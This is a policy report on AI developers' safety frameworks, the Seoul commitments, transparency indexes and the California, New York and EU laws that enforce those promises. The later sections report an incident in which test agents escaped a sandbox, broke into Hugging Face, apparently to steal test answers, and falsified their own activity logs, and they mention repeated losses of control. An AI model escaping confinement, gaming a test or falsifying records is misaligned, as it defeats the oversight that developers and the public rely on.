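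Version 2.0 goes some way towards separate treatment by distinguishing developers of models from developers of applications and from organisations that only use AI systems. According to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Version 2.0 also combines multiple-choice questions with written answers. The multiple-choice questions should make it easier to count how many organisations claim to follow a given practice, but they do not make the claims more reliable.

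Supporters can point to climate reporting as a reason for patience. Saeri and colleagues describe how companies first reported their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, then adopted a common framework that later became the basis of mandatory standards. After Britain legally required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors. The G7's questionnaire, by contrast, is voluntary and does not call for a specific quantity such as emissions. Saeri and colleagues want reporting frameworks to have companies state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one.

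### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Academic researchers already rank AI developers in the way the G7's participants oppose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Its 100 indicators, worth one point each, cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it after release. A company can earn a point by disclosing a bad practice, so the index does not grade safety, though the separate AI Safety Index tries to.

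*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score, which had risen sharply in the second edition, fell almost as far in the third.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised |
| Source of information | Researchers' own search | Reports from all 14 companies | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' own search for 6 |

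The indicators stayed the same in 2024, so they don't explain the rise. This time, however, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of these disclosures earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, only four points higher than in 2023. Most of the improvement therefore came from companies disclosing information they had not made public before.

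The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators, the companies and the way they gathered information all at once. They added indicators on practices such as acquiring data and monitoring model use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI tied with Midjourney for the lowest score, 14.

The newcomers can't account for the whole fall, because six companies that the index had scored before also lost points:

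| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Harder indicators probably lowered all six scores, but they probably don't fully explain why Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only two. Mistral did not submit a report in 2025, which may have lowered its score, although Anthropic did not submit one either and lost only five points. Some companies certainly became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

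The averages alone do not show how much of the 17-point fall came from the new indicators. To find out, researchers would have to score the same companies in both years on the unchanged indicators. A score of 41 on the new indicators may represent more disclosure than 37 on the old ones, although Wan and colleagues describe transparency as back at its 2023 level.

The index gives mixed evidence on whether ranking discourages openness. In 2024, every company that was being scored for a second time published new information, even though it knew the researchers would rank it. A year later, only half as many companies submitted reports. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to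 other businesses, which may ask for this kind of information before they buy.

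## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to decide in advance which risks they would not accept, and to stop work on a model if they could not keep it within those limits. This commitment is more demanding than disclosure. Four more companies joined later. Twelve of the 20 have published the safety framework they promised, but four leading developers have since weakened their pledges to pause. One of them, Anthropic, still delayed a training run for safety reasons in late 2026.

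### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on May 21, 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the original signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Magic, NVIDIA, 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. The UK government updated the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on February 7, 2025 to add signatories.

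Each company would publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what it then does. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, contains three central promises:

- **Thresholds:** The company will set out the point at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It will explain how it chose that point and give examples.
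- **Halting:** "In the extreme", the company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.
- **Transparency:** The company will tell the public how it is carrying out these promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. This is much more precise than the White House commitments, which only required companies to test for dangers and report on them.

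But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The promises also cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. A signatory with weaker models could argue that it has nothing to halt, though it would still be committed to publishing a framework.

The commitments also say that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, as long as companies publish the changes and their reasons. This clause covers every numbered paragraph, including the one that contains the promise to halt. A company that publishes and explains its changes can therefore loosen its framework without breaking the Seoul commitments.

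Several outside experts welcomed the commitments as a beginning. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. These are the results in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

| | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
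|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document is the policy on severe risks that the companies had promised.

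Some of the twelve frameworks predate the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve. The commitments probably account for some of that growth, since they set a deadline and most of the new frameworks came from signatories that previously had no framework. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and did not publish its final version until August.

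The promise to publish a framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check, and at least two companies had still not kept it well over a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, found no published framework at Mistral or at Zhipu (now Z.ai).

A published framework may also lack what its author promised to put in it. METR recorded which elements each of the twelve contained in December 2025:

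| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only six of the 20 signatories had all three elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This test is slightly stricter than the commitments, which let companies define thresholds by something other than a model's capabilities, such as an estimate of risk. A company might also read "not to develop or deploy" as letting it choose between the two. Even so, Cohere had none of the three.

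### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the twelve documents in far more detail. They work, or worked at the time, for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They took 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each one. For example, a passing mention earned 10%, and a detailed treatment with minor gaps earned 75%. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

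The criteria fall into four groups, and each group counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four, which gives an overall score of 34%. These are some of the results:

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
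| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best passage any of the twelve had written on each subject. It would score 54%, three times the median. Companies therefore cannot blame their low scores entirely on the immaturity of the field, because a competitor has often written something better. The gap is widest on governance, where companies could borrow practices from banks and airlines. On risk analysis, even the imaginary company reaches only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

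Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires. A company with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. The researchers also checked whether a framework described a process without judging its quality, so a company could gain marks for a threshold set far too high.

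The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to tell when a model has breached a risk threshold, but outsiders mostly can't. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify. For instance, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is reached when a model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. Two honest experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the help was meaningful.

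Few companies planned to let anyone else judge whether they had kept their commitments. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. G42 committed to yearly external audits of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked.

G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone can check whether they scored G42 generously.

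### The missing model card for Grok 4

xAI scored 75% in the study for its promises to tell the public about risks, tying with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI for the highest score on that criterion. Yet in July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and limits, even though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues cite this case as an example of what their method cannot detect.

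xAI's draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on tests of cyberattack skills exceeded them. In August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, xAI published its final framework without those thresholds. METR still credits the final version with some quantitative thresholds, and it is unclear whether the draft bound the company. But someone who read only the final version would not learn that Grok 4 had exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

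Releasing a model without a system card would break some companies' own frameworks but not others'. Amazon, G42, Magic and Meta commit in their frameworks to some form of model documentation. OpenAI commits to publishing test results and its reasoning for "major deployments", but it can decide which deployments are major. Google DeepMind lists the capabilities it tracks but, according to Stelling and colleagues, does not commit to system cards. Any of these companies that omitted a card could still be neglecting the broader Seoul promise of transparency, which sets no deadline and does not mention cards.

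A developer can also finish testing a model before its public release but after its own staff have started using it. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use, and that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Under the Seoul commitments, companies assess risks before they deploy a model, but the text leaves unclear whether giving it to thousands of employees counts as deployment. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this timing, which readers can't determine from the other companies' disclosures.

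### How the wording changed

Companies have rewritten their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023 to version 3.4. Four appeared before 2026 and five from February 2026 onwards.

Some revisions broadened what the companies' frameworks cover. Google DeepMind's, for example, now includes manipulation and misalignment. Other revisions gave companies more discretion. The Google DeepMind examples compare versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, and the xAI examples compare its February and August 2025 texts.

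| Company | Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pausing | A unilateral commitment to pause | Will consider pausing, depending on competitors |
| Google DeepMind | AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Written case that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
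| Google DeepMind | Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to it | No commitment |
| xAI | Telling law enforcement | "immediately" | "we may notify" |

The second row shows how a small deletion can make a threshold untestable. An outsider with the right data could have estimated whether research was moving at twice its 2020–2024 pace, but "substantially" faster specifies neither a rate nor a period for comparison.

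Anthropic made the most prominent change. Its earlier policy described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks at acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that three other companies had also weakened their commitments. OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements based on what competitors do, and drops the first version's workstream for identifying new categories of risk. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments. Meta wrote in the framework METR examined in 2025 that it would "stop development" of a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk, but one reviewer concluded that Meta had also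 backslid on pausing.

Meta's pledge already had a large exception, because a model reaches the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta lists. A Meta model would not reach it if a rival had already released a model that could do the same.

The Seoul commitments allowed all of these changes on one condition, that the companies publish their reasons. Anthropic gave up the stronger promise but met this condition by explaining its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, so those two companies seem to have neglected the condition. Without a clear justification, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

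### The AI Safety Index and its publisher

The finding that four leading developers have retreated comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with strong views of its own. It aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology and published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The institute uses the index to press companies for specific changes, recommending, for example, that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing.

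For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

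| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. A C+ corresponds to 2.3 and a B− to 2.7, and the institute appears to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The index's text lists its grade as C+ in one place and C in others. OpenAI's apparent fall from C+ in the previous edition may reflect a very small change in its score.

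The overall grades also cover much more than the Seoul promises, including military work and scores on safety benchmarks. One of the ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for openly opposing the ban.

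This problem affects the finding about pause pledges less, because anyone can compare two versions of a framework. The finding also agrees with what Stelling and colleagues found at Google DeepMind and noted at Anthropic. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because SaferAI supplied the institute with its indicators and evidence on safety frameworks.

The revised frameworks allow companies to proceed in circumstances where they had once promised to stop, but do not show that any company intends to do so. Some of the panel's comments go beyond this evidence. On the Future of Life Institute's web page for the index, Russell argues that companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

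### Why companies say they need room to change

The companies' main argument is that if one developer stops and the others carry on, a less careful company may release the same dangerous model a few months later. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole industry.

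Anthropic had built this reasoning into its policy before version 3.0. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because the extra risk it added would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest heavily in making the case to the US government for regulation.

This is a serious argument, and a rigid promise to stop could well do harm if only the most careful company kept it. But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model that is 5% riskier than the other's latest one. After ten releases the risk is 63% higher, although no single release raised it by more than 5%. Google DeepMind has added a provision to its framework that lets it justify a release by how little risk the release adds relative to competitors.

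The second argument is that companies now understand the risks better. They wrote their first thresholds before anyone had much experience measuring dangerous capabilities, and some were bound to be wrong. In the British government's announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the view that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk.

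Better knowledge can justify moving a threshold or replacing a test, but it does little to justify changing "will" to "may" or no longer naming the people who review a decision. If learning were the main cause of such changes, some thresholds would probably also become more exact over time.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made their support conditional on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

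### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its security and improve the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

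In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for its next generation of models. This is close to the Seoul signatories' promise to hold back a model until their safeguards were good enough. Anthropic did this without other companies, nine months after giving up its commitment to pause alone.

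The delay is better evidence of restraint than any wording in a framework, because it put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less clear that the delay cost shareholders money. Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks, and its shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them.

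Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes does not, and that circumstances have at times forced its decisions.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the model it starts in January should benefit from better methods.

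Lifland saw more value in a second measure. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future AI more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment, and proposed that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that the waiting periods stay in place throughout a period of very rapid progress:

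| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and the forecasters themselves want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Olle Häggström, who also wants companies to stop, was much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the offer of 14 days so inadequate that it was nearly beyond words.

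The pause could be worthwhile even if it delays dangerous capabilities only briefly. Anthropic's stated aim was to improve its security and alignment before training, and six extra weeks of that work could matter a great deal. But the estimate weakens any suggestion that the company has slowed the race much.

More importantly, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic will meet its higher standard. Amodei announced the delay after the company had decided on it, and did not tie it to a published threshold. If training starts in January, outsiders will not know whether the company fixed the problems or decided to stop waiting. Outside checks are possible in principle, since Anthropic had recently let METR review internal data and interview staff about the pace of its research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a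 year earlier.

### Promises that their makers can rewrite

A framework can bind a company until the company changes it. Outsiders can check whether a developer followed the version in force when a model was released, which is why METR's archive of old versions is useful. But this offers little protection when versions change quickly, as when Anthropic issued two in April 2026. A company that expects to miss a threshold can revise it first and then comply with the new one.

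The risk to its reputation restrains a company from withdrawing a safety promise, but so far that risk looks small. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the panel still ranked Anthropic first, with the same C+ as before. That may be fair, since the company remained ahead of its competitors in most areas. It also means that a developer can withdraw its most important promise without falling in the best-known ranking.

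Stelling and colleagues suggest that a company can use a framework to work out its own approach to new risks or to let outsiders hold it to account. They find that current frameworks are better suited to the first purpose, for which frequent changes and flexible language are reasonable. But the Seoul signatories also promised to be accountable and to explain how outsiders would be involved in checking them.

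Companies could keep much of their flexibility and still make the promises harder to escape. They could publish a list of changes with each new version, as Stelling and colleagues recommend. They could also agree that a weaker rule will not apply to any model already in training, and have an outside auditor confirm it. xAI would then at least have had to explain why it dropped a threshold a month after releasing a model that exceeded it.

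Anthropic's record in 2026 suggests that things other than a written pledge can make a company hold back. Its leaders chose to delay when no published rule required them to, but they could as easily have gone ahead without breaking a public promise. A California law already in force by then allows fines of up to $1 million when large developers violate their own frameworks.

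## Laws that make AI companies' published safety promises enforceable

California lets leading AI developers write their own safety frameworks, but since January 1, 2026, it has been able to fine them for breaking those frameworks. New York will be able to do the same from 2027, and the EU has a related rule. California has not yet brought any publicly known case seeking a penalty under its new law. It sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's AI agents attacked another company, but under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

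### What California's law requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on large developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

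1. **Publish a framework** on catastrophic risk. It has to describe the company's thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it manages risks from using its models internally.
2. **Follow that framework.**
3. **Explain changes.** The company has 30 days to publish any material change and a justification for it.
4. **Report on each new model** by the time of release, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report.
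5. **Avoid misleading statements** about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
6. **Report to the state.** The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must also send regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The public cannot obtain any of these documents.

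A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million depending on the severity of the violation. For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6%.

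SB 53 turns parts of the Seoul commitments into legal duties. A large developer that released a new frontier model today without any report on its risks, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would be breaking the law. Large developers must also justify removing a threshold from their frameworks.

But the law sets no minimum standard for what a framework promises. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company that writes "we may notify" the police can hardly break that promise. A company can also weaken a rule it is about to break, and the public may not find out for a month.

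Earlier drafts were stricter. The committee's analysis lists what legislators removed to satisfy opponents, including independent audits starting in 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million, and public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models. Without the audits, the state has to find violations through the companies' own documents, employees who come forward, or outside groups. The law protects employees who report violations to the attorney general if their job involves managing the risk of critical incidents.

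*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of California's law. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step but says California will have to get better at evaluating what companies tell it.

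### New York and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a framework and adhere to it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this version cut the maximum penalties by 90%. One important difference from California's law is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could perhaps make vague duties more precise without a new statute.

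In the EU, the AI Act has required frontier developers to adopt a safety policy since August 2025. Companies can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that does not sign the code must still show that it meets them in some other way.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
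| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office making rules | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU dates and penalties are those in the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

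OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had tested the model for that ability and not found it, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

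Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute shows that enforcing a promise a company wrote itself depends heavily on who interprets it. OpenAI set out its narrower reading in the system card it published with the model. It would have had a much stronger defence if it had amended the framework first. The exemption for good faith might not help OpenAI, because it applies to misleading statements and not to a failure to follow the framework. A court could settle what the words meant, but only if the attorney general sued.

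### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safeguards and confined them to an isolated environment. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

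OpenAI did not have to report this under SB 53. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, and a third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to produce this behaviour does not count.

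KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as the kind of evaluation that the law excludes. That is open to argument, because some of the agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. The state would still have had to show that the falsification materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

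Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits.

The outside research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's terms. They examined 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded, the questions that mattered most for judging whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

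### The promise to halt at "Critical"

The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI had broken a more important promise, to "halt further development" of a "Critical" model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

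A later article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), quotes several experts who thought the models had met the definition. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but conceded that the wording left room for dispute. The definition also refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

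The framework is only partly voluntary in California, though the article describes it simply as voluntary. No law required OpenAI to promise a halt at this threshold, but once OpenAI published the promise in a framework covered by SB 53, it had a legal duty to keep that promise.

Less than a month later, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had hit a critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This is a rare case of a published threshold leading a company to pause work. But pausing only some work may fall short of the halt OpenAI had promised, and outsiders cannot tell whether the main cause was the law, the framework or embarrassment over the events of July.

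### Suing over a misleading promise

Governments could punish some false safety promises long before SB 53. Under consumer protection law, a company can be liable for deception if it makes a public claim that misleads customers about something important to them. This applies even without an AI-specific law or a signed agreement.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it was missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

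One allegation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI made public no more than a third of them. SB 53 would not have closed this gap, because companies report even the incidents it covers to the state in confidence.

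The older law gives Bonta some advantages. It covers practices that caused no deaths, and the state can ask for court orders, repayment and the surrender of profits. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the total depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 incidents against each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it counted each misled customer, they could be far higher.

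No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring, and that the July attack had not affected its customers' data. The state may find it hard to prove what adequate monitoring would have been. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on instructions in prompts, to control the models they are testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

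Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that is also pressing the company.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices across the United States, has opened its own inquiry. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not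 a finding that either company deceived anyone.

Under consumer protection law, a company can reduce its risk of a deception case by saying less about safety. SB 53 partly corrects this weakness by requiring large developers to publish some safety information.

### Whether companies now promise less

The threat of fines for broken promises gives companies a reason to make weaker ones. If one developer promises to stop at a threshold and another promises only to consider stopping, only the first is likely to be penalized for continuing past it. Companies weakened their commitments when the EU's disinformation code was about to gain legal force, dropping almost a third of the measures they had accepted.

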